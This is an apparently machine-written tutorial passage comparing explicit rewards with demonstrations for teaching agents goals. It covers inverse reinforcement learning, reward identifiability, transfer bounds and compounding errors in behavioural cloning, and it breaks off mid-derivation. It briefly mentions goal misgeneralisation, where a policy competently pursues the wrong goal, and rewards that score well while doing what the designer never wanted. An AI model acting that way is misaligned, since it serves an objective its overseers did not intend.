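# Teaching an agent its goal by explicit reward or by demonstration: which carries over better to new settings

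## Rewards, demonstrations and what it means to transfer

A learning agent is a program or robot that chooses actions, observes the results and adjusts its later choices. Its designer has to give it a goal, and there are two main ways to do so. The first is an explicit reward, a score for states, actions or outcomes that the designer writes down or computes by a fixed rule. A chess program, for example, might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second is demonstration, in which a teacher does the task and the agent learns from a recording that contains no scores.

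Good rewards are often hard to write. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for any action that widens the difference. This reward leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, and the designer has to weigh each added term against the others. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early paper on learning from experts, also uses driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to specify. Most drivers make those trade-offs without being able to state them, so a recording of their driving is easier to get than a formula. But the recording shows what the driver did on one road on one day without showing the reasons for it.

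The missing reason starts to matter when the setting changes. Here, an agent's learning transfers if the agent does what the teacher intended in a setting that differs from training. A situation is out of distribution if it differs from the training situations in a way we can name.

### States, rewards and returns

Teaching by reward and teaching by demonstration can both be described using a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which for a robot might include its position, its load and the condition of the floor. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a next state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. These probabilities are called the dynamics. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability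 of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less: a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The agent's objective is the expected return:

$$J_P(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

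Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that makes this as large as possible. One family of methods, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives in full, lets the agent act, adds up the reward $R(\tau)$ of each run $\tau$, and then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

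Training makes actions from high-scoring runs more probable and actions from low-scoring runs less probable. The subscript $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the agent generated the runs itself.

### Copying the teacher, or inferring the teacher's reward

The simplest use of demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each recorded situation. Dean Pomerleau applied it to driving in the late 1980s. For a set $D$ of recorded states and actions, the quantity to minimise is

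$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

A policy that gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 at that state, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the squared difference usually replaces the logarithm. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains that minimising this loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the policy under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. The formula doesn't include the goal. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, says the objectives are implicit in the demonstrated behaviour, and the hope is that a faithful copy will serve them.

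Cloning and reinforcement learning both update the policy along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Cloning gives this term a weight of 1 for every recorded action, while reinforcement learning weights it by the return. Cloning also uses the teacher's actions instead of the learner's. An experiment that compares the two methods therefore changes both the form of the signal and the source of the data, unless the experimenter holds one of them fixed.

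Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, in the sense that the teacher's policy $\pi_E$ maximises it:

$$\mathrm{IRL}(\pi_E) = \left\{\, r : \pi_E \in \arg\max_{\pi} J_P(\pi; r) \,\right\}$$

The learner then optimises a reward from this set, usually one of many.

Reward models learned from human preferences lie between the two routes. People choose between pairs of behaviours, and developers fit a neural network to those choices. As *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes, they then use the network to derive a score for the agent to maximise, so the agent has a reward that nobody wrote down. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons and even hand-written rewards as different kinds of evidence about a single underlying reward.

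### A delivery robot in two buildings

Suppose a robot has to carry parcels from a loading dock to a desk along one of two aisles. The right aisle takes 5 steps and the left takes 7, and the floor of the left aisle is wet on the day the demonstrations are recorded. The teacher goes right in every demonstration.

There are at least three possible reasons the teacher took the right-hand aisle. The building may have a rule that robots keep to it, the teacher may have been avoiding the wet floor, or that aisle may have been the shorter route. The designer's reward, +1 for a delivery and −0.1 per step, has no term for aisles or floors.

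Each reason corresponds to a reward function. The shorter-route reason uses the written reward unchanged. The reward for the rule subtracts 1 from any trip that leaves the right-hand aisle, and the reward for the wet-floor reason subtracts 1 from any trip that crosses a wet floor. Suppose the robot then moves to a second building with three aisles: left (5 steps, wet), middle (7 steps, dry) and right (9 steps, dry). With no discounting, the returns are as follows.

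| Why the teacher kept right | Training: right | Training: left | New: left | New: middle | New: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule | **0.5** | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 | **0.1** |
| A wet floor that day | **0.5** | −0.7 | −0.5 | **0.3** | 0.1 |
| A shorter route | **0.5** | 0.3 | **0.5** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the training building, the right-hand aisle is best under all three readings, and its return is the same under each. More recordings made there on equally wet days would not distinguish them, however many there were. In the new building, each reading leads to a different aisle. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) makes the same point with the example of baking a cake. If an expert has shown the agent how to bake it in one kitchen, and the agent will only ever work there, any two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen are equally good. Another kitchen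 may offer options that the first one lacked, and then the choice between those rewards matters.

Unlike the other two readings, the rule is a constraint, a limit on how the robot may reach its goal that is separate from the goal itself. The table writes it as a penalty of 1 for convenience, but with a penalty of only 0.1 per step, a robot gets more reward by breaking the rule when the right-hand aisle is more than ten steps longer than the alternative. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, keep the constraint separate from the reward. They maximise the reward only over policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget. If the cost counts steps outside the right-hand aisle and the budget is zero, no policy that breaks the rule is allowed, however much time it would save.

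### Four things to carry into the new building

"Reward or demonstration" describes only how the robot got its goal. There are four possibilities for what it takes with it to the new building.

- A policy trained on the written reward. The robot practised in the first building, learned to turn right because that was quicker, and now runs the same policy unchanged. It may well turn right again and spend 9 steps where 5 would have done. (Where a policy competently pursues the wrong goal like this although its training reward was correct, the name for it is goal misgeneralisation.)
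- A policy copied from the demonstrations. This one may also turn right. Neither the cloning loss nor the practice runs included a junction with three exits, so what happens there depends on how the policy extrapolates.
- The written reward, optimised afresh. The robot plans or practises in the new building, finds that the left-hand aisle earns 0.5, and drives across the wet floor. Under the shorter-route reading this is exactly right.
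- A reward inferred from the demonstrations, optimised afresh. The robot goes left, down the middle or right, depending on which of the rewards that fit the recordings the algorithm settled on.

Turning right in the new building complies with any rule to keep right, but it is poor evidence that the robot learned such a rule, because a copied habit would produce the same turn. A better test would be to send the robot through the first building from the far door. The familiar aisle would then be on its left, so it would go left if it had a habit of using that aisle and right if it had learned the rule.

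We also learn little from counting how often the robot matches the teacher. The recorded route has five steps but only one real decision, at the junction. A policy that agrees with the teacher everywhere else scores 80% and takes the wrong aisle. Arora and Doshi raise this problem in general terms and prefer to compare the returns of the two policies under the true reward. They acknowledge that this requires someone to know the true reward. The experimenter knows it in a simulation, but usually nobody does when the teacher is human.

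A robot that re-optimises its reward in a new building also gets information about that building, from a map or practice runs, that a fixed policy lacks. Comparing this robot with one that runs a frozen copy of the teacher's policy therefore partly measures the effect of having that information.

### Ng and Russell's hypothesis

The argument that rewards transfer better than policies goes back to the paper that set out the inverse problem, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They call the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi argue that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier dynamics, will probably make an old policy unusable, and that there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies,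 and if the new environment has extra states, the learner may only need to extend the reward to them, whereas it might have to discard the policy.

For the delivery robot this is plausible as far as it goes. Block an aisle, and +1 and −0.1 still rank the routes that remain, while a policy that turns into the blocked aisle is stuck. But the argument takes for granted that the reward is the teacher's own. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who cite Ng and Russell's idea as the motivation for the whole field, turn that assumption into something one can check. Leaving aside a smoothing term that they add to the objective, a recovered reward $\hat r$ transfers to a set of dynamics, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for every $P$ in the set

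$$\max_{\pi} J_P(\pi; r_E) - J_P(\hat\pi_P; r_E) \le \varepsilon$$

where $r_E$ is the teacher's reward and $\hat\pi_P$ is the best policy for $\hat r$ under $P$. The learner optimises its own reward, and the teacher's reward does the marking. By this measure the robot's written reward has a shortfall of 0 in the new building if the teacher wanted the shorter route, 0.6 if there was a rule, and 0.8 if the teacher was avoiding wet floors.

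The claim is therefore a hypothesis, and a fair test of it has to control for more than the form of the signal. The variety of the training data can matter more than anything else. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated small artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions and gave each method 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert. They then measured the worst shortfall across 1,000 sets of dynamics that were not used in training. When all the demonstrations came from a single setting, the copied policy had a smaller shortfall than the inferred reward, 15.05 against 18.18 (both multiplied by 100). This is the opposite of what Ng and Russell's claim would suggest, even though the inferred reward was optimised afresh in every test setting.

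Spreading the demonstrations evenly over ten quite different settings cut the inferred reward's shortfall to 3.15. The shortfall was 4.91 for an imitation method that was built to cope with varied dynamics but still carried over one fixed policy. The inferred reward therefore did better than imitation once the data was varied, but the gap between them was far smaller than the gap between narrow and varied data. But in a second collection, where some settings resembled one another and others stood apart, spreading the demonstrations evenly cut the inferred reward's shortfall only to 19.59, about the same as the 20.01 of a policy cloned from one setting. Letting the algorithm choose which settings to get demonstrations from reduced the inferred reward's shortfall to 12.63.

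Who generated the data also matters. In that experiment every method learned from the same simulated expert, which is unusual. An agent trained on a reward normally generates its own experience, including wrong turns and how to recover from them, while a skilled teacher may never show a wrong turn. If the reward-trained agent then does better in a new building, the cause may be the reward or the experience of wrong turns. One way to find out is to record that agent's best runs and train another agent to imitate them.

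## What demonstrations can reveal about a reward: the theory

Ng and Russell's hypothesis is about the teacher's own reward, but a learner that works from demonstrations sees only what the teacher did. Whether it can infer the reward from this behavior depends on whether the reward is identifiable, meaning that an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would single it out.

Strictly speaking, behaviour never identifies a single reward. As Arora and Doshi point out, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Behaviour also cannot distinguish a reward from the same reward doubled or, in a task that never ends, from the same reward with 3 added at every step. These two changes are harmless, since they leave the ranking of policies the same in any environment. The learner can rule out the zero reward by assuming that the teacher had some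 reason to prefer one action to another. The harmful ambiguities are those like the delivery robot's, where the rewards favour the same behaviour in one building but different behaviour in the next.

### Moving reward through time

Ng, Harada and Russell described one source of ambiguity, potential shaping, in 1999. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $R$ with

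$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high $\Phi$ and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run the terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every run from a given starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, whichever route it takes. The sum contains no transition probabilities, so this holds under any dynamics. A learner that has learned $R'$ instead of $R$ can use it in a building with new corridors and wetter floors without performing any worse.

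Changing the discount factor, however, can make the choice of $\Phi$ matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can go straight from the start to the end or pass through a midpoint. If $\Phi$ is 10 at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the step into the midpoint gains 9 and the step out loses 10. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and the two cancel. With the same rewards at $\gamma = 0.8$, the loss is discounted to 8, and the route through the midpoint looks better by 1 than it should. $\Phi$ could equally be 1,000 at the midpoint, which would make the distortion 100 and might outweigh everything the teacher cared about.

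### Moving reward between outcomes

Skalse and Abate define another kind of ambiguity that does depend on the dynamics. Two rewards differ by redistribution over next states if every action has the same expected reward under both, but they divide it differently among the states the action may lead to.

Suppose pressing a button on a machine leads to outcome A or outcome B with probability 1/2 each, and waiting is worth 0.5. Let $R_A$ be a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, and $R_B$ a reward of 0 for A and 2 for B. Pressing is worth 1 under either reward, so a teacher with either one presses every time, and we couldn't work out which reward the teacher has even from a million recordings. If the machine is then changed so that A comes up 90% of the time, pressing is worth 1.8 under $R_A$ but only 0.2 under $R_B$, and an agent that has only the recordings can't determine whether to press or wait.

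| Teacher's reward | Press, A at 50% | Press, A at 90% | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_A$ (A = 2, B = 0) | **1** | **1.8** | 0.5 |
| $R_B$ (A = 0, B = 2) | **1** | 0.2 | **0.5** |

If the teacher's reward is $R_A$ but the learner has inferred $R_B$, the learner will wait and lose 1.3 each time. A single demonstration on the adjusted machine is enough to show which reward is the teacher's, because the teacher presses under $R_A$ and waits under $R_B$.

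One press on the adjusted machine still leaves a range of possible rewards. Any A and B that add up to 2 make pressing worth 1 on the old machine, and with such values pressing beats waiting on the adjusted machine whenever A is above 0.375. The press is also weaker evidence if the teacher makes mistakes. A common model of an imperfect teacher is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value and $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better action. At $\beta = 1$, a teacher with $R_A$ presses the adjusted machine 79% of the time and a teacher with $R_B$ presses it 43% of the time, so one press favours $R_A$ by a little less than two to one.

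Over many recordings, though, a noisy teacher of this kind reveals more than a perfect one. Both show that pressing beats waiting, but the noisy teacher's rate of pressing also shows by how much, since mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. If we know $\beta$, and that waiting is worth 0.5, the two machines give us two equations in two unknowns, and we can solve for A and B. Skalse and Abate prove the general version for a single environment. The complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational teacher determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states, while an optimal teacher's policy leaves more possibilities open.

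One thing in this literature is easy to trip over. Many papers write the reward as $r(s,a)$, without the next state, and potential shaping then becomes

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

with the old dynamics $P$ baked in. Treat A and B as states with rewards of their own, and set $\Phi$ to 2 at A and −2 at B. On the old machine the expected bonus for pressing is zero, so the reward for pressing stays as it was. Leaving A costs 2 and leaving B earns 2, which turns $R_A$ into $R_B$. So a proof that the learner has found the reward "up to potential shaping" is good news about new dynamics if the reward depends on the next state, and bad news if it doesn't.

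### What one environment leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that, in the training environment, any reward that fits the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational teacher ranks all policies in the same order as the teacher's own reward.

The guarantee disappears when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two sets of dynamics that differ, even slightly and in only one state, some pair of rewards produces identical behaviour under the old dynamics but has different best policies under the new ones. Their stronger result uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and bounds the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong one. Whatever the teacher's behaviour was, the rewards that fit it include pairs at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to it. Both results also hold when the discount factor changes, provided that the agent's actions have some influence on where it goes.

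They illustrate this with a slippery grid. A robot that steps right lands to the right, to the upper right or to the lower right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward might be 1 for landing anywhere on the right-hand side and −1 for anywhere on the left. A second might be −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. A step to the right averages 1 under both. On a dry grid, where the robot always lands in the direction it steps, the first reward still favors stepping right over left, but the second favors stepping left.

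That is an odd thing for a teacher to want, and I think the theorem looks less alarming when we consider how extreme the rewards have to be. The proofs allow rewards of any size. Suppose the chance of A on the button machine rises only from 50% to 51%. Pressing is then worth 1.02 under $R_A$ and 0.98 under $R_B$, so it is still the better choice under both. A reward that fits the old recordings but makes waiting the better choice has to be something like −25 for A and 27 for B. A learner that could rule out values above 10 or below −10 would choose correctly on the adjusted machine.

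Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two sets of dynamics differ by using the shaping adjustments that leave behaviour unchanged. For each set of dynamics, these adjustments form a flat subspace of the space of all rewards, and the angles between the two subspaces measure the difference. They prove that a reward inferred from one teacher can't transfer perfectly to every small change in the dynamics. But if the possible rewards come from a bounded set, the inferred reward's shortfall stays below a limit that depends on how well that reward fits the demonstrations and on the largest angle between the old and new subspaces. One teacher can therefore be enough for a building much like the old one.

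### What a second environment adds

For a building that is not much like the old one, the learner needs more varied evidence. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when two teachers are enough. They assume that both have the same reward $r(s,a)$ and that each maximises it plus a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for keeping its actions random. Any reward that explains one teacher's policy $\pi$ then has the form

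$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $v$ is an unknown number for each state. With one teacher, $v$ could be anything. With two teachers in different environments, the two expressions for $r$ have to match for every state and action. If there are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, this gives $|S||A|$ equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes nobody's behaviour. The learner can therefore recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

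$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

Here $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ are the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. With 20 states, the rank has to be 39.

The two environments may even have the same dynamics. Demonstrations from a patient teacher and an impatient one in the same building can be enough, if the available actions lead to sufficiently different places. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features also helps, since that leaves fewer unknowns.

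Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of teachers is enough to identify the full reward if part of the state changes by itself, unaffected by anything else, as the weather and the stock market do in many models. For example, a teacher who gets a reward of 1 for every rainy day behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about rain. This ambiguity is harmless while the agent can't affect the weather, but it would matter for a robot that controls sprinklers. However, transfer doesn't require identifying the full reward, and Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward that fits two teachers leads to the best policy in a third environment.

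The rank condition is either met or not met, which causes trouble when the recordings are finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with two teachers who want to be in state 1 of a two-state world. In one teacher's environment, actions have no effect on where it goes next. In the other's, one action in one state has a very small effect, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. Yet both teachers also look almost optimal under the opposite reward, because they had almost no influence on where they ended up. A learner could infer that reward and head for the wrong state as soon as its actions had a substantial effect.

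They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. If both teachers are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, its shortfall under any dynamics whatever is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the two teachers' dynamics once we set aside the direction that all dynamics share, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. Going from an angle of 60° to one of 10° makes the bound about 33 times worse.

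The constants are a bigger obstacle. For the usual randomness bonus, the bound contains the factor $e^{2R/(\tau(1-\gamma))}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ is the weight on randomness. If $R = \tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor alone is about 485 million. The theorem shows that two sufficiently different environments are enough in principle, but its guarantee wouldn't cover a data set of any realistic size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that the bound covers the worst case.

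### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach is to restrict what the reward may depend on, as Fu and colleagues did in 2018 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their method trains a classifier to tell the teacher's steps from the learner's, while the learner trains to make its steps indistinguishable from the teacher's. The classifier contains a reward term $g$, which may depend only on the state, and a separate shaping term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$. $h$ is meant to absorb the potential shaping, leaving $g$ equal to the teacher's reward plus a constant.

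Their proof relies on a condition on the dynamics that later researchers criticised as too idealised. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rank test instead. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the teacher follows its best policy. They argue that, as the discount factor approaches 1, a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if $\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = |S| - 1$. They add that large environments will nearly always pass this test if we treat the unknown transition probabilities as random.

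But the test is too easy to pass. Suppose a robot has two buttons, which work the same way in every state. The left button takes it to B two-thirds of the time, the right button takes it to C two-thirds of the time, and both take it to A the rest of the time. The teacher prefers B to C and always presses left. There are three states and $\mathbf{P} - I$ has rank 2, so the environment passes. Yet the demonstrations contain no information about the value of A, because the robot goes there equally often with either button. A could be worth 100 or −100, and the robot would need to know which in a new environment where a button leads straight to A.

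Rolland and colleagues cite a stricter condition for state-only rewards, from Cao and colleagues (2021), that handles this case correctly. It requires the differences between the actions' transition tables to have rank $|S| - 1$, which is 2 here. The two buttons differ only in exchanging B for C, so the rank is 1.

### Choosing what to ask the teacher

If a second environment can settle what the first left open, it makes sense to choose that environment deliberately. To choose settings for demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measure how much the teacher's policy would change if the reward changed in a given direction. On the original button machine, raising the value of A and lowering that of B by the same amount leaves the teacher's policy unchanged, so further demonstrations there give no information about the difference between A and B. Demonstrations on the adjusted machine do give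 information about that difference.

The algorithm starts by cycling through all the available settings until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the setting expected to add the most information to that estimate. Villin and colleagues prove that the worst shortfall across the available settings then falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds of demonstrations. That rate doesn't depend on the number of settings, although the paper's bound on the length of the opening phase does. The rate is the same for settings outside the collection, but some error may remain no matter how much data the learner gets. For example, if every available machine gives A and B equal odds, the learner can't determine which one the teacher prefers.

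A teacher can also give feedback by choosing between two runs, correcting a run or triggering an emergency stop. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these with demonstrations. It treats each piece of feedback as one or more inequalities that the reward must satisfy, and measures how large a set of rewards remains. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations left the smallest set, because each one implies that the teacher's action was at least as good as every alternative at every step. With unlimited feedback, choices between runs left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

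The button machine shows why the order can change. No demonstration on the original machine separates $R_A$ from $R_B$, because the teacher can't choose between A and B. But we can show the teacher one run that ended in A and one that ended in B and ask which was better. The answer distinguishes the two rewards without any change to the machine. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from relying on demonstrations rather than from using only one environment. Larian and colleagues also show, however, that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity, so their method picks the environments first and then looks for feedback within each that is informative and easy to collect.

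### When the teacher's mistakes are unknown

All these results depend on a rule that connects the teacher's reward to its actions. Skalse and Abate examine what happens when the learner has the wrong rule. If the learner only has to find the best policy for the training environment, the Boltzmann model works even when it is wrong, as long as the teacher tries every action sometimes and the best action most often.

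Under this model, the inferred reward is much more sensitive to errors in the dynamics and the discount factor that the learner attributes to the teacher. Suppose a teacher with $\gamma = 0.8$ takes 5 now over 6 one step later, because the later reward is worth only 4.8 to it. A learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ will conclude that the later reward is less than 5.56, when it is actually 6. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake in the dynamics or the discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, although the worst cases again involve large adjustments that cancel under one discount factor and not under the other. People probably don't have a single discount factor. Many behavioural studies suggest that they discount hyperbolically, which means they are most impatient over short delays.

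Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that a learner can't work out both the teacher's irrationality and the reward from behaviour alone. A teacher who presses the button on the earlier machine might have reward $R_A$ and choose well, or might have the exact opposite reward, −2 for A and −0.5 for waiting, and always choose the worst option. Both explanations predict a press on the original machine and on the adjusted one, and they agree on every other machine too. Varying the environment resolved the earlier ambiguities, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

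The perverse explanation only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible one. Skalse and Abate summarise the result by saying that a learner looking for the simplest joint account of reward and irrationality will always have degenerate solutions available to it.

The main reply is to add information from outside the recordings. Skalse and Abate review several attempts. Evans and colleagues (2016) built a form of hyperbolic discounting into the model of the teacher, and Singh and colleagues (2018) built in attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model of the teacher can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model of the teacher in a separate step from the reward, and had significant practical difficulties.

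This reply handles the extreme cases well. Hardly anyone believes that teachers systematically choose what they like least, and assuming that they usually choose better than chance is enough to rule out the opposite reward. Milder cases are harder because this assumption doesn't settle them. A teacher who always takes the right-hand aisle might be following a rule or a habit, and would do better than chance either way. To tell which, the learner needs an assumption about habits or other evidence, such as the teacher's own explanation.

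### Real teachers and neural networks

Real teachers depart from the theorems' assumptions in other ways. The two-teacher results require both teachers to have the same reward, but a person in a crowded building may care more about collisions than the same person in an empty one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume that every state has some minimum chance of occurring, but skilled teachers tend to avoid the states where a mistake would do the most harm. Some preferences don't fit any reward of the standard form, and Skalse and Abate leave constraints out of their analysis, so these guarantees may not cover a rule such as "keep to the right".

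Neural networks violate a different set of assumptions. Rolland and colleagues work with a finite table of states, while Villin and colleagues and Larian and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. If wet floors aren't among those features, the learned reward can't take them into account, however many demonstrations there are. A network that learns its own features avoids that limit, but it can also represent far more rewards that fit the same demonstrations, and the rewards it assigns to unfamiliar states are extrapolations. The theorems also assume that the learner can find the best policy, or one close to it, for the reward it has inferred. In practice, finding that policy takes another training run, which can fail even when the reward is right.

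Training might also help. On the slippery grid, a network might well learn the plain reward for going right rather than the one that favors diagonals, and then a single environment would have been enough. None of these theorems predicts which reward a network will learn.

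## How copied behaviour and written rewards fail in unfamiliar states: the theory

An agent can copy a teacher's actions without inferring the reward behind them, or its designer can write a reward and do without a teacher. Both methods can work well in the situations the teacher or designer had in mind. In other situations, an agent that copies is prone to mistakes that lead to further mistakes, while an agent with a written reward may score well and still do something its designer never wanted.

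### How small mistakes add up

In behavioural cloning, the learner trains on states the teacher reached, but once it runs on its own, its actions determine which states it reaches. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can worsen the learner's performance.

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copied policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states on the teacher's own runs. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the teacher would have done and so sees what the teacher would have seen. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most the sum of its error rates up to that step, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the recordings no longer tell us anything about its behaviour, so we have to allow for the full cost of 1 at every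 step. If $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy, then

$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi_E) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{mistake by step } t) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, which is the highest cost a run can have, so 99% accuracy on the teacher's states does not guarantee a cost below the maximum. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected cost would be about $T\varepsilon = 1$.

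The worst case is possible. For example, a car that always steers wrongly at the first step of a 100-step drive, leaves the road and never gets back spends all 100 steps off the road. Its error rate on the recorded drive is 1 in 100, because it would have steered correctly in the other 99 states. If the 1% chance of error is spread evenly over the steps instead, the car spends about 37 steps off the road on average.

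Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a linear model that learned to predict a human player's steering in a kart-racing video game from the screen image. It did almost as well on held-out recordings as on its training recordings, so it wasn't overfitting. But it still failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra data brought the failure rate close to zero.

The track stayed the same, but the kart had steered itself close to the edge of the road. The recordings contained few such states because the human stayed in the middle. On a new track, the learner may be in unfamiliar states from the start.

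### Asking the teacher about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The teacher drives first, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and in each state it reaches, the teacher gives the action they would have taken. The learner doesn't carry out this action, but adds it to the old data and retrains on everything before driving again.

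To see why this helps, imagine that the learner drives for $t$ steps and the teacher takes over for the rest of the run. Now let the learner drive for one step longer before the handover. The two arrangements differ in a single decision. If the learner decides as the teacher would, the cost doesn't change. If not, let $u$ be the most that one wrong decision can add to the cost when the teacher drives from then on. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes $T$ of these changes, so

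$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. If the teacher can always get back to the middle of the road at a cost of 3, the extra cost for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ is at most 3. If the road runs along a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the squared term comes back.

In the kart game, DAgger cut failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of examples from the teacher. Both learners were trained on the teacher's steering, without any scores, but in DAgger the teacher provided it for situations that the learner's own driving led to. The failures in this game therefore came from where the data was collected, not from the use of demonstrations.

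DAgger needs a teacher who is available throughout training. That is easy to arrange when the teacher is a program, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) revisits the method for agents built on language models. It is harder when the teacher is a human driver, because a half-trained car gets into situations too dangerous to put a person in.

### When cloning does better than the bound

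The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given, but longer recordings contain more data, which should lower the error rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) accounted for this by measuring how far the copy departs from the teacher over a whole run.

A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. The learner has a list of $N$ deterministic policies, one of which is the teacher's, and picks one that matches all $n$ recorded runs. Consider a policy that departs from the teacher somewhere in more than a fraction $p$ of runs. The chance that it matches $n$ recordings anyway is at most $(1-p)^n$, which is less than $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any such policy on the list does so is therefore less than $Ne^{-pn}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, we need

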